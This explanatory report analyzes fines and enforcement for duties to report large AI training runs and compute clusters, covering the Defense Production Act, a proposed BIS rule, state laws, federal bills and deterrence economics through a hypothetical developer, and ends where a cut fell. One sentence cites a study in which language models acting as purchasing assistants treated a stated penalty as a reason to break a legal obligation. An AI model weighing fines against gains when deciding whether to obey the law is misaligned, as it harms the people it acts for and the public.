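# Penalties and enforcement for reporting duties on AI training runs and compute clusters

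## What a reporting duty requires and how it can be broken

A reporting duty in artificial intelligence (AI) law is an obligation to tell a government body specified facts by a set time. The facts may concern the training of a large model, the computers used to train it, the finished model, or an incident in which the model caused harm. A developer under a reporting duty may go ahead once it has filed, whereas a licensing law would require it to wait for approval before training or releasing a model. Enforcement means whatever a government does to make companies comply, including fines, criminal charges, inspections, court orders and exclusion from contracts or trade. Enforcement is harder here than in most fields because the companies are few and very rich, and they hold most of the information that would show that a report is missing or wrong.

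A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. A computer sets these numbers by feeding data through the model, measuring the error in the output, adjusting the numbers slightly and repeating these steps a vast number of times. The whole job is called a training run. For the most capable systems, it takes months and occupies much of a company's computing power (Belfield, 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*).

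Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in a training run. Several US laws apply above 10^26 operations, and a firm that trains, or has begun training, a model above the legal threshold is a frontier developer. A computing cluster is a group of machines on a fast network that can work together on one job, and its capacity is measured in operations per second. A cluster with a capacity of 10^20 operations per second, working at its theoretical maximum, would reach the threshold in 10^26 / 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days. No cluster sustains its maximum, and at 40% of that rate the run would take 29 days. A cluster ten times larger, also at 40%, would take about three days. A government that asks only about runs already in progress could therefore miss one that begins and ends between two reporting dates.

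Belfield argues for notice before training because developers and governments often learn what a model can do only after its training or even its release, and by then someone may have misused or stolen it. Early notice gives officials time to ask how the company will protect the weights and what tests it plans. Compute serves as the trigger because it is visible in advance. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives three properties that set it apart from data and algorithms: large runs need physical facilities and a great deal of power, governments can restrict access to advanced chips, and operations can be counted. Compute is still a proxy for danger, and Belfield concedes that the approach would lose much of its appeal if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, weakened the link between compute and capability.

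### The federal duty of 2023 to 2025

President Biden created the first federal duty of this kind with Executive Order 14110, signed on October 30, 2023. Section 4.2 of the order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports. Companies had to report if they were developing, or showed an intent to develop, potential "dual-use foundation models", which are broadly capable models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. They had to describe their current and planned training, who held the model weights, how they protected the weights, and the results of their red-team tests, which are organized attempts to find dangerous flaws. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power.

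Until the Secretary set other thresholds, the order covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. It also covered clusters of machines in a single data center with network links of over 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second.

Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President gather information from industry for the national defense. It covers reports, record-keeping, inspections of books and premises, and sworn testimony. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, used this authority to send a mandatory survey to the known developers on January 26, 2024.

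In September 2024, BIS proposed in the Federal Register to turn the one-time survey into quarterly reporting (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024). On the 15th of January, April, July and October, a developer would notify BIS by email of any training run above 10^26 operations, or any large cluster, that it had under way or planned for the next six months. BIS would then send questions, which the developer would have 30 days to answer. The developer would have 14 days to complete an incomplete filing and seven days to clarify an answer. For each of the next seven quarters after a notification, a developer with nothing new to report would have to confirm that to BIS.

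BIS expected the rule to reach between zero and 15 companies, and all new respondents together to spend 5,000 hours a year complying. With 15 respondents, that is about 330 hours each, a trivial amount for a company that can afford such a run. A company would therefore have little reason to break the duty just to save on paperwork. It would have more reason to do so to keep its plans and security arrangements secret, though BIS promised to treat the filings as confidential.

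The rule never became final. President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, through Executive Order 14148 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

### The law in December 2026

No general US federal law now requires developers to report training runs, though the European Union requires notification for models above a lower compute threshold. In Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, Trump asked developers to give the government up to 30 days with a new model before releasing it to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline.

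The administration has since warned companies about late reporting without creating a duty to report. In October 2026 the leaders of its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents, and they planned a system for laboratories to give early warning of events such as breaches and hacks. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force's first official meeting discussed no new laws or rules. In December six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to dates for hiring an outside auditor, forming a safety team and setting internal standards. These pledges are also voluntary, and the list of them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) does not include reporting on training runs.

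A federal standard could come from the Federal Communications Commission or from Congress. In *Executive Order No. 14365. Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, issued in December 2025, Trump told the commission's chairman to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. Congress has several bills before it, none of which has become law. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares a revised version with two newer proposals, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce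 Department with power to block dangerous models. A fourth bill goes further and would require developers of advanced AI to obtain a permit, as Wilkins (2026) reports in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*.

The binding rules are state laws in California, New York, Illinois and Connecticut. They mainly require a developer to publish a safety framework (its plan for finding and limiting severe risks), issue a report when it releases a model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. This emphasis matches the advice given to California's governor in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The report recommended public transparency, outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and the reporting of harm after release, and none of its eight principles calls for notice of a training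 run.

State penalties for a missing framework or a concealed incident are evidence of how legislators punish AI developers for failing to disclose information, but they are not penalties for an unreported training run. A developer could publish a sound framework, spend six months training a model above 10^26 operations without telling any official, suffer no incident, and issue a full model report on the day of release. It would still have met the main requirements of these state laws. A developer that conceals a serious incident breaks state law even if every official already knew about the run.

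### Five ways to break the duty

If Congress enacted a duty like the one in the BIS proposal, a developer could break it by failing to report, by filing a late, incomplete or false report, or by obstructing a check. These violations differ in what the government loses and what it would have to prove, so no single enforcement tool suits all of them.

A developer can fail to report without meaning to, because the definitions leave room for mistakes and convenient readings. Biden's order applied the threshold to all the compute that went into a model, while BIS applied it to "any AI model training run". Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations on pretraining, the long first stage, and another 4 × 10^25 on later fine-tuning. The model's total of 1.2 × 10^26 operations brings it under the order, but under the BIS wording the developer could argue that it had carried out two runs, each below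 the threshold. A developer could also miscount its operations. BIS specified that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, so a developer that counted the pair as one would halve its total.

The natural tool for failures of this sort is a civil penalty, a sum of money owed to the government for breaking a law, without a criminal conviction. If the run is still going, an injunction is more useful to the government. This is a court order to file the report or to stop training until the report is filed, and disobeying it can be punished as contempt. Deliberate concealment may justify a criminal charge. The agency also needs a valid control number for its request, because under the Paperwork Reduction Act nobody can be penalized for ignoring a federal request for information that lacks one. BIS acknowledged this in its Federal Register notice.

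The harm from a late report that is true and complete depends on what the government could have done in the meantime. On the BIS calendar, a developer would list on April 15 everything it planned until October 15. If it filed in May, the government would still learn of an August training run before it started, but if it filed the following winter, the model might already be on sale. A civil penalty that grows with each day of delay fits this breach better than a flat fine, which gives a developer that has already missed the deadline no financial reason to hurry.

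Incomplete reports call for a milder first response, because many of them will be careless rather than evasive. BIS would have told the developer what was missing and allowed 14 days to supply it. But the proposal set no limit on the number of rounds, so a developer that left something out each time could delay a complete report by 56 days over four rounds, not counting the time officials spent reading. At some point a civil penalty has to replace the reminder. The procedure also works only for gaps that officials can see. They will notice a blank answer about cybersecurity, but to find a second cluster that the filing never mentions, they need an inspection or a subpoena, which is an agency's demand for documents or testimony that a court can enforce.

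A false report is worse than a missing one in that it gives officials a reason to stop looking. A developer might state 9 × 10^25 operations for a run that used 1.3 × 10^26, or affirm that it has nothing to report while a new run is under way. A knowing lie is the clearest case for a criminal charge against the company or the person who signed the report, while a careless error should bring civil penalties. False reports are hard to detect. Ansari observes that the American, European and British regimes all rely on compute figures that developers supply themselves, and that none has an independent technical means of verifying them. The best evidence available today is the records of chip-hours, power draw and network use that cloud providers already keep for billing. Those records do not add up work split among several providers, and they do not cover developers that train in their own data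 centers. To check those developers, inspectors would need the companies' own logs.

The law has to treat obstruction as a separate breach, because if it punished only the failure to report, a company with something to hide would gain by destroying the proof. A developer obstructs a check when it turns inspectors away, withholds records that the law entitles them to see, or deletes those records. A court can order the developer to admit inspectors or comply with a subpoena, and destroying records warrants a criminal charge. If a company keeps refusing, the government can resort to exclusion, by ending its federal contracts or cutting off its supplies. Belfield suggests making access to large numbers of advanced chips conditional on submitting to oversight. Exclusion is severe, and awkward where the government itself depends on the company's models, so it suits persistent defiance much better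 than a missed reporting deadline.

### A hypothetical case

One example makes the tools easier to compare. A developer with revenue of $50 billion a year spends $1 billion on the compute for a training run that it should have reported by April 15. The report is accurate and complete but arrives 300 days late, on February 9 of the next year, after three more quarterly reporting dates have passed. Since the largest runs take months, the training may well be over by then and the model in use.

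The developer takes in about $137 million a day. The compute for the run costs a little more than a week's revenue, or 2% of the year's, and a penalty of $1 million would equal about ten and a half minutes of revenue. Some real developers are larger, such as Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, which each have revenue of well over $100 billion a year.

The figures don't show why the report was late. An engineer may have miscounted operations, with the company filing as soon as someone noticed. Or executives may have known the due date and deliberately kept the run quiet until the model was ready to sell. The delay and the sums are the same in both cases, but a prosecutor could build a case only on the second.

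## Maximum fines in current law and in bills before Congress

The only federal duty to report AI training runs, in force from 2023 to 2025, rested on the Defense Production Act. Under the Act's penalty clause, in 50 U.S.C. § 4555, anyone who willfully fails to comply with that section, or with a rule or order under it, faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. A president could issue a new reporting rule under the Act without Congress, but could not increase the penalty, because only Congress can set the penalty for a federal crime.

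State laws and the bills now in Congress instead use civil penalties with much higher maximums, from $1 million for a single violation to $2 million for each day a violation lasts.

### The Defense Production Act

Congress raised the maximum fine from $1,000 to $10,000 in 1992 and has not changed it since. Consumer prices have risen about thirteenfold since the Act passed in 1950, so $10,000 now buys less than $1,000 did then. An official who willfully discloses a company's confidential filing faces the same maximum fine as a developer that never files its report.

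A company can be fined more than $10,000 because section 3571 of title 18 of the U.S. Code sets default maximum fines for federal crimes. A court may impose a fine up to the greatest of three amounts: the figure in the law that creates the offense, the default for that class of offense, or a sum based on the money gained or lost. A lower figure in the law that creates the offense applies only if that law exempts the offense from section 3571 "by specific reference", and section 4555 contains no such exemption.

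The default maximum fine depends on the longest prison term that the offense carries, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Sentencing Classification and Default Federal Criminal Fines by Authorized Prison Term*. A breach of the Defense Production Act carries up to one year in prison, which makes it a Class A misdemeanor, the most serious class below a felony. For that class, section 3571 allows fines of up to $100,000 for an individual and $200,000 for an organization. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Violations, penalties, and remedies* still gives $10,000 as the maximum "provided by the Defense Production Act". That figure is correct for the Act alone, but a court could impose a larger fine under section 3571.

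Willfully failing to file a tax return is a closely parallel offense, also a misdemeanor with a maximum sentence of one year. The tax code sets a maximum fine of $100,000 for corporations. But Justice Department guidance (2024) gives the corporate maximum as $200,000, because prosecutors also apply section 3571. The same reasoning should hold for a developer that willfully fails to file a report on a training run.

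One way prosecutors could seek a fine above $200,000 is to charge several offenses. In an example from the U.S. Sentencing Commission (2005), an organization convicted of three felonies, each with a $500,000 maximum fine, faces up to $1.5 million in total. The developer in the hypothetical case missed its April reporting deadline and three later ones. If each missed deadline counted as a separate misdemeanor, the maximum fine would be $800,000.

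A court can instead impose the alternative fine, which is twice the gross gain from the offense or twice the gross loss to someone else. This fine has no upper limit, so in principle it could be large enough to matter to a very large company. But it would be hard to show that the gain came from the failure to report, because the developer could have filed on time, trained the same model and earned the same revenue. The filing would have been confidential, so it would also be hard to argue that failing to file kept information from competitors.

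The developer's only clear saving is the cost of the paperwork. At BIS's estimate of about 330 hours a year and a rate of $150 an hour, that is about $50,000, and twice that amount is below the $200,000 default. Under a 2012 Supreme Court ruling, a prosecutor with evidence of a larger gain would have to prove it to a jury beyond a reasonable doubt. The judge can also decline to apply the alternative fine if calculating it would unduly complicate or prolong sentencing.

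Judges must consider a company's size and resources when they choose a fine, along with any steps it took to discipline the people responsible. These factors can move the fine toward the maximum but cannot raise the maximum. An executive could face prison as well as a fine of up to $100,000, which the company may not pay unless the court finds that state law expressly allows it.

### Why willfulness matters more than the amount

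Section 4555 punishes only willful failures, so most late and incomplete reports would go unpunished even if Congress multiplied the $10,000 fine by a thousand. In federal criminal law, "willfully" usually means that the defendant knew its conduct was unlawful. In the hypothetical case, an honest miscount is not a crime, so the company could not be fined for it. If executives deliberately did not report, the company could be fined up to $200,000 for one offense, which is about two minutes of its revenue.

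The section provides no civil penalty. To impose a civil penalty, an agency usually has to show only that a violation is more likely than not, and many statutes allow penalties for carelessness or for any breach at all. Under the Defense Production Act, the government would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt both that the report was due and that the company knew it. The Act also puts all litigation under the Attorney General's control, so BIS would have had to persuade prosecutors to bring a misdemeanor case against one of the world's richest companies.

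A defendant could also dispute whether a quarterly report on training runs meets the Act's conditions for collecting information. The Act requires regulations ensuring that a competent authority defines the scope and purpose of an inquiry before it begins, and that no adequate data are available from another federal agency. The information must also be necessary or appropriate to administering the Act, which since 2003 has expressly included studies of the industrial base for national defense. A company that sincerely believed the report did not meet these conditions might use that belief as evidence that it had not acted willfully.

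If a developer refuses to answer, the government's better remedy is a court order to comply, which the Act also provides. An order can make the company hand over the report, but it does not penalize the company for the months in which the government had no information.

### Whether the Act is still in force

The Defense Production Act was still in force on December 5, 2026, but most of it was due to expire on December 11 unless Congress renewed it. Congress has recently renewed it for months at a time. Taxpayers for Common Sense records a lapse in October and November 2025. Later that winter, the annual defense bill moved the expiry date from January 30 to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A stopgap spending bill, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), then extended it to December 11. GovConWire's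 *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the president signed that bill on September 2.

The government still uses the Act despite its short renewals. President Trump invoked it in October to increase oil production (Jeyaretnam, 2026, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*). One bill, H.R. 7688, would extend it by five years (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*). In late November, lawmakers were also discussing another stopgap funding bill (Rosenberg, 2026, *White House Sends Congress ‘Anomalies’ Requests for Stopgap Funding*). Such a bill continues most government funding by default, but it would extend the Defense Production Act only if it contained a clause extending it, as the September bill did.

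If the Act lapsed, the government could still prosecute a violation committed before the expiry date, even if it opened the case afterwards. Section 4555 also lets the President demand reports for two years after the Act ends. But the Code lists section 4555 among the provisions that expire, so a company would have some grounds to contest a new demand made during those two years.

### California, New York and Illinois

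The state laws impose civil penalties, so they avoid the main weakness of the Defense Production Act, which is that the government needs a criminal conviction. California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million before passing the bill. Only the state's Attorney General can sue, so competitors and members of the public cannot bring a case if the Attorney General declines to.

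SB 53 applies to all frontier developers, but its penalty clause covers only those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They can be fined if they fail to publish or send a required document, make a prohibited false statement, fail to report a serious incident or do not follow their own safety frameworks. A developer with less revenue that trains an equally large model, such as a new laboratory with several billion dollars from investors but no product to sell, has some duties under the law but faces no fine under this clause.

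New York's RAISE Act allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. The legislature had passed maximums of $10 million and $30 million, but negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul lowered them. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and uses the same $500 million revenue threshold as California. Illinois's 2026 act, which also requires outside audits, has the same maximums of $1 million and $3 million.

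The higher maximum fine matters only if the state brings more than one case or proves more than one violation. A developer that conceals a single training run for years might still be a first offender when the state finds out. For the hypothetical developer, the difference between the two maximums is small anyway, since the lower one equals about ten minutes of revenue and the higher one about half an hour.

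New York cannot have an enforcement record until its law takes effect. In California, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made an early public allegation in February 2026, accusing OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model as a high cybersecurity risk under its own framework. The group argued that this rating required safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developers' intentions, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI denied any violation. It said the safeguards were required only for models that had a high cybersecurity rating and could also work independently for long periods, but acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

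An outside group could make the accusation only because the dispute concerned documents that OpenAI had published. Nobody outside the company could compare a secret training run with a public promise in the same way. The case also shows a drawback of fining companies for breaking their own frameworks. Because the company writes the framework, it can use any vagueness in the text as a defense. A duty to report every training run above a set number of operations would leave less room for this kind of argument.

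### Daily fines in the federal bills

The bills in Congress differ from the state laws mainly in setting fines by the day. The table lists the daily fines reported for four of the bills. It omits a proposed fine of $10 million a day for disobeying an emergency order, because that fine is for a different breach.

| Bill | Proposed fine | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | $1 million per violation per day; $10,000 a day for developing a model without a current registration | Introduced in the House in July 2026; not enacted |
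| AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) | $2 million a day | Introduced in the House; not enacted |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill (S. 2938) | At least $1 million a day | Introduced in the Senate in September 2025; not enacted |
| Warner bill (S. 5061) | At least $100,000 a day | Introduced in the Senate; not enacted |

All four bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

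The two Senate bills set minimum fines by using the words "at least". Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, a judge could not fine a developer less than $1 million a day, even if the judge thought that excessive for a clerical error. The House bills state what a developer could owe for each day. The duties also differ, since the AI Incident Reporting Act deals with incidents, while the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would require developers to put their most advanced systems through a federal evaluation program.

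The FRONTIER Act comes closest to requiring developers to report training runs, because they would have to register. In the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the threshold of 10^26 operations includes the original run and any later fine-tuning or other substantial modification, so a developer could not stay below it by counting one model's training as two runs. The text also covers developers from the time they start training, so they could not avoid the law by delaying the end of a run.

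The bill puts heavier duties on larger companies. A "large" developer has had revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. The hypothetical developer is at least "large", as its $1 billion training run alone meets the spending test. It would be "very large" if it spent a total of $10 billion on AI over three years.

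A company has to meet both tests, which leaves a gap like California's but smaller. A laboratory that had spent $5 billion in three years but earned only $40 million would not be a large developer. The official in charge of the rules could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending by regulation, but the text gives no power to lower them. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing, Congress would have to change the law to cover those models.

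Under the bill, a company that develops a model without a current registration would owe $10,000 a day, a hundredth of the $1 million rate for other violations. Yet failing to register would hide the developer from the regulator. The low fine makes sense for a company that forgets to renew on time, but not for one that never registers because it wants to keep the government from knowing what it is training. The $1 million rate could apply if such a company also breached other duties, such as publishing a safety framework, but the regulator would first have to find the company and prove that each of those duties applied to it.

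### The hypothetical case under each ceiling

The next table applies the fines to the developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, whose report is 300 days late. It treats each law or bill as if it covered the report, counts one violation, and applies daily fines for all 300 days. The Defense Production Act figures also assume that the executives acted willfully.

| Law or bill | Fine in the hypothetical case | Share of annual revenue |
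|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, its own maximum | $10,000 | 0.00002% |
| Defense Production Act with the general fines statute | $200,000 | 0.0004% |
| California SB 53 | $1 million | 0.002% |
| New York and Illinois, first violation | $1 million | 0.002% |
| New York and Illinois, later violation | $3 million | 0.006% |
| FRONTIER Act, no registration | $3 million | 0.006% |
| Warner bill | At least $30 million | At least 0.06% |
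| FRONTIER Act, other violations | $300 million | 0.6% |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | At least $300 million | At least 0.6% |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | $600 million | 1.2% |

The highest figure is 60,000 times the lowest, and most of the difference between the state laws and the House bills comes from counting each day of delay separately. Under the FRONTIER Act's main fine, a developer would owe $1 million on the first day, the same as California's maximum for the whole violation. It would owe $30 million after 30 days and $300 million after 300. The table's amounts for the federal bills therefore depend on a court accepting that a late report is a new violation every day until the company files it.

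The states' original maximum fines would have changed the result less than counting by the day does. California's $10 million would have been 0.02% of the developer's revenue, and New York's $30 million for a later violation would have been 0.06%. The New York figure equals the Warner bill's minimum fine for a 300-day delay.

Even the $600 million fine under the AI Incident Reporting Act is less than the $1 billion the developer spent on compute for the training run. A fine of $2 million a day would take 500 days to match that spending, and a fine of $1 million a day would take 1,000. The FRONTIER Act's registration fine of $10,000 a day would take about 274 years.

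The same fines would be much larger relative to a small company's revenue. A developer that barely met the FRONTIER Act's lower revenue test would have about $17 million in annual revenue, so a $300 million fine would equal roughly 18 years of revenue. For the hypothetical developer, $300 million is a little over two days of revenue, and whether that would change its behavior depends on how likely it thinks the government is to find out.

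## How large a fine must be to deter

A company that wants to maximize its profit will obey a reporting duty if the expected penalty for breaking it is larger than the expected gain. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the probability that the government imposes it. In an example from *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025), a company with a 1% chance of paying a €1 million fine has an expected loss of €10,000.

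Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, explained offenses in the way economists explain other choices. People commit an offense if they expect more benefit from it than from using their time and money in some other way. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, reduce this to a single condition. If g is the gain from a violation, f is the fine and p is the probability of paying it, a company breaks the law only when

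g > p × f

To deter a company, the fine must exceed g / p, where g is the gain from a violation and p is the probability of being fined for it. Dividing by p makes up for the violations that go unpunished. If a company expects to be fined for one violation in five, it keeps the gain from all five, so the fine must be larger than the five gains combined.

The formula assumes the company cares only about the average outcome. In Becker's model, someone who dislikes risk responds more to a larger fine than to an equal percentage rise in the probability of paying it, while someone who likes risk responds more to the rise in probability. The formula also assumes the company keeps its gain after paying the fine. If a court made the company hand over the gain too, that money would count toward the total penalty the formula requires.

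### What a developer gains by not reporting

The gain from breaking the duty is whatever the developer earns beyond what it would have earned by complying. Skipping the paperwork saves only about $50,000 a year, so any large gain has to come from saving time, keeping secrets from rivals or avoiding scrutiny.

A report could lead officials to ask for more tests or better security, and the developer might postpone its release to satisfy them. Suppose the developer takes in $50 billion a year and the new model would add 10% to that. Each day of delay would cost about $13.7 million in sales, so avoiding three days of delay would be worth about $40 million, and avoiding 30 days about $400 million. The benefit would be smaller after subtracting the cost of serving customers and any sales that were only postponed, but it could be larger if a delay would let a rival release its model first and keep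 the customers.

Secrecy is probably worth less, because rivals would learn of a confidential filing only through a leak. If the developer estimated a 1% chance of a leak that would cost it $1 billion, not filing would be worth $10 million to it.

If a developer sees a 5% chance that reporting a run will lead to a court order against the run and a $2 billion loss, it gains $100 million, on average, by staying silent. This gain is largest when the developer knows something about the model that would alarm officials. The largest fines may therefore be needed to get developers to report the runs that the government most needs to know about.

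A developer whose engineer miscounts operations may have saved money by not checking the count, even if it did not choose to break the law. Suppose a check costs $500,000 and lowers the chance of a missed report by 10 percentage points. If a missed report has a 20% chance of being sanctioned, the check pays for itself only when the fine exceeds $500,000 / (0.10 × 0.20), or $25 million. Deterring even carelessness may therefore require a fine well above the maximums in state law.

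### The probability of a sanction

Before a developer pays a fine, officials have to discover the breach, prove it and impose the penalty. If they discover 40% of breaches and half of those cases end in a fine, the probability that a breach leads to a fine is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%.

Violations are hard to discover even though officials can easily identify developers. New York, for example, opened a registration portal for them in November 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), but a list of companies does not show what each one is training. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) points out that the regulator must prove non-compliance while the company holds most of the information, which gives companies considerable room to evade the rules.

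Discovering a violation also does not guarantee a fine. In September 2026 the Midas Project again accused OpenAI of breaking California's law, this time by not publishing promised risk assessments for its latest models (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). Even if such an accusation is correct, the company owes no fine unless the state's Attorney General brings a case and wins or settles it.

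A company acts on its perceived chance of being caught, which may differ from the true one. Polinsky and Shavell note that people can take a year or more to grasp a change in enforcement. If an agency quietly doubled its inspections, it would at first catch more violations but deter few additional ones.

### The hypothetical case

Suppose the developer in the hypothetical case gained $40 million by failing to report for 300 days and expected a 20% chance of a sanction. A fine would have to exceed $200 million ($40 million / 0.20), or 0.4% of its annual revenue, to deter it. If the gain were $400 million, the fine would have to exceed $2 billion, or 4% of revenue.

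The next table shows the amount that a fine must exceed as both inputs vary.

| Gain from not reporting | 5% chance of sanction | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 million | $80 million | $20 million | $8 million | $5 million |
| $40 million | $800 million | $200 million | $80 million | $50 million |
| $400 million | $8 billion | $2 billion | $800 million | $500 million |

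Doubling the gain has the same effect as halving the probability, but the gain matters more in the table because it varies by a factor of 100 from top to bottom, while the probability varies by a factor of 16 from left to right. The range of plausible gains is wider still, from the $50,000 of paperwork to hundreds of millions of dollars. A legislature choosing a maximum fine should therefore worry most about underestimating the gain.

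The government has more control over the probability, and raising it reduces the necessary fine most when it is low. If the gain is $400 million, raising the probability from 5% to 20% cuts the necessary fine by $6 billion, while raising it from 50% to 80% cuts the fine by only $300 million.

The formula also gives the largest gain that each existing or proposed fine could deter. If the chance of being fined is 20%, the $200,000 fine available under the Defense Production Act and the general fines statute has an expected value of $40,000, which is less than the cost of the paperwork. California's $1 million fine could deter gains of up to $200,000. For a report that is 300 days late, the FRONTIER Act's main fine of $300 million could deter gains of up to $60 million, and the AI Incident Reporting Act's $600 million fine could deter gains of up to $120 million. Either bill's fine would deter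 the $40 million breach but not the $400 million one.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that weak detection matters more than low fines, using an example from Indian data-protection law in which the maximum fine is 25 times the assumed annual cost of complying. A fine that large can deter even if the chance of paying it is small. The same reasoning would apply to the FRONTIER Act, under which a probability just above 13% would be enough to deter a developer who stood to gain $40 million. It fails for California's fine, because even a developer certain to pay would lose only $1 million of that gain.

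### Whether rich companies need larger fines

Polinsky and Shavell, with the Cato Institute (2006), a libertarian research group, argued against the common assumption that a rich company needs a larger fine because it would hardly notice a small one. They made the argument in a brief to the US Supreme Court about $79.5 million in punitive damages against the tobacco company Philip Morris.

The brief accepts that wealth matters when someone breaks the law for pleasure. It might take $5,000 in damages to stop a rich person from destroying a neighbor's flower garden out of spite, but only $500 to stop a person of modest means. When the motive is money, the gain from breaking the law and the damages are both measured in dollars. Anyone who can avoid $200 in damages by buying a $100 safety device should buy it, whether their annual profits are in the thousands or the billions. *Punitive Damages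 and the Rule of Law* also concludes that a defendant's wealth is irrelevant to deterrence.

If two developers with revenue of $5 billion and $50 billion would each gain $40 million by not reporting, and each sees a 20% chance of a sanction, the fine must exceed $200 million to deter either one. A fine's share of revenue is therefore a poor measure of whether it deters. The FRONTIER Act's $300 million fine is 0.6% of the larger company's revenue, but at a 20% chance its expected value is $60 million, which exceeds the $40 million gain.

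A company's wealth limits how large a fine it can pay. A laboratory with $30 million in assets cannot pay $200 million, so a higher maximum fine would not deter it any further. This makes very small companies harder to deter with fines than rich ones.

A company's size can still matter indirectly, because larger companies often gain more from a violation. If a new model adds 10% to revenue, 30 days of those added sales are worth about $40 million to a developer with $5 billion in annual revenue and about $400 million to one with $50 billion. At a 20% probability, the necessary fine is about 4% of annual revenue for both. This is a reason to scale fines to revenue when officials cannot measure the gain directly. But revenue is only a rough guide, because a new laboratory with few sales may gain more from one secret run than an established company that earns most of its money from advertising.

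Another reason for larger fines is that the managers who choose to break the law do not pay them. Polinsky and Shavell observe in *Punitive Damages* that the cost often falls on shareholders and customers instead of the guilty employees. An executive who would earn a $5 million bonus for an early release might take a risk that is bad for the company, because the company can usually do little more to punish them than fire them.

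Shavell (1997), in *The Optimal Level of Corporate Liability*, analyzed how much liability a company should face when it has limited control over its employees through pay and dismissal. A nuclear plant operator earning $50,000 a year could cause hundreds of millions of dollars of harm. The company might pay the operator $70,000 so that losing the job would hurt more, but it will pay extra only to the extent that this reduces its own liability. Higher liability would make the company pay for more care, but would also raise its prices above the true cost of its product. Shavell found that the best level of liability could be above or below the harm, and thought the result was mainly of theoretical interest. The result gives weak support for fining rich companies more. Polinsky and Shavell's survey instead suggests criminal penalties for employees whom a company cannot control through pay and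 dismissal.

Small fines may also fail because people treat them as prices. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied ten day-care centers in Haifa, Israel. Six of them introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then less than $3, for parents who collected a child at least ten minutes late. Late arrivals in those centers almost doubled, and stayed high after the fine ended. Lateness did not change noticeably in the four centers without a fine. Gneezy and Rustichini suggested that parents had feared some unknown consequence if they were late too often, and inferred from the fine that nothing worse would happen. They expected a very large fine would have stopped the lateness.

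The result may not be general. *Is a Fine Still a Price?* (Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues) recreated the situation in online surveys and found that people expected to be late less often when there was a fine. But *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve language models as purchasing assistants and found that stating a penalty could lead them to treat a legal obligation as a calculation that favored breaking it.

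None of these experiments involved company executives, but the day-care explanation fits a low statutory cap well. Under California's law, a developer knows that it can be fined at most $1 million for one violation, and a developer with $40 million to gain could treat that as a fee. The fine is too small relative to the gain, so a poorer developer with the same gain could make the same calculation.

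### Preventing the breach or paying for the harm

A fine can instead aim to make the company pay for the harm it causes. Polinsky and Shavell show that the fine should then equal the harm divided by the probability of a sanction. A company facing this fine will still break the law if its gain exceeds the harm. In their theory, that is a good outcome because society as a whole comes out ahead.

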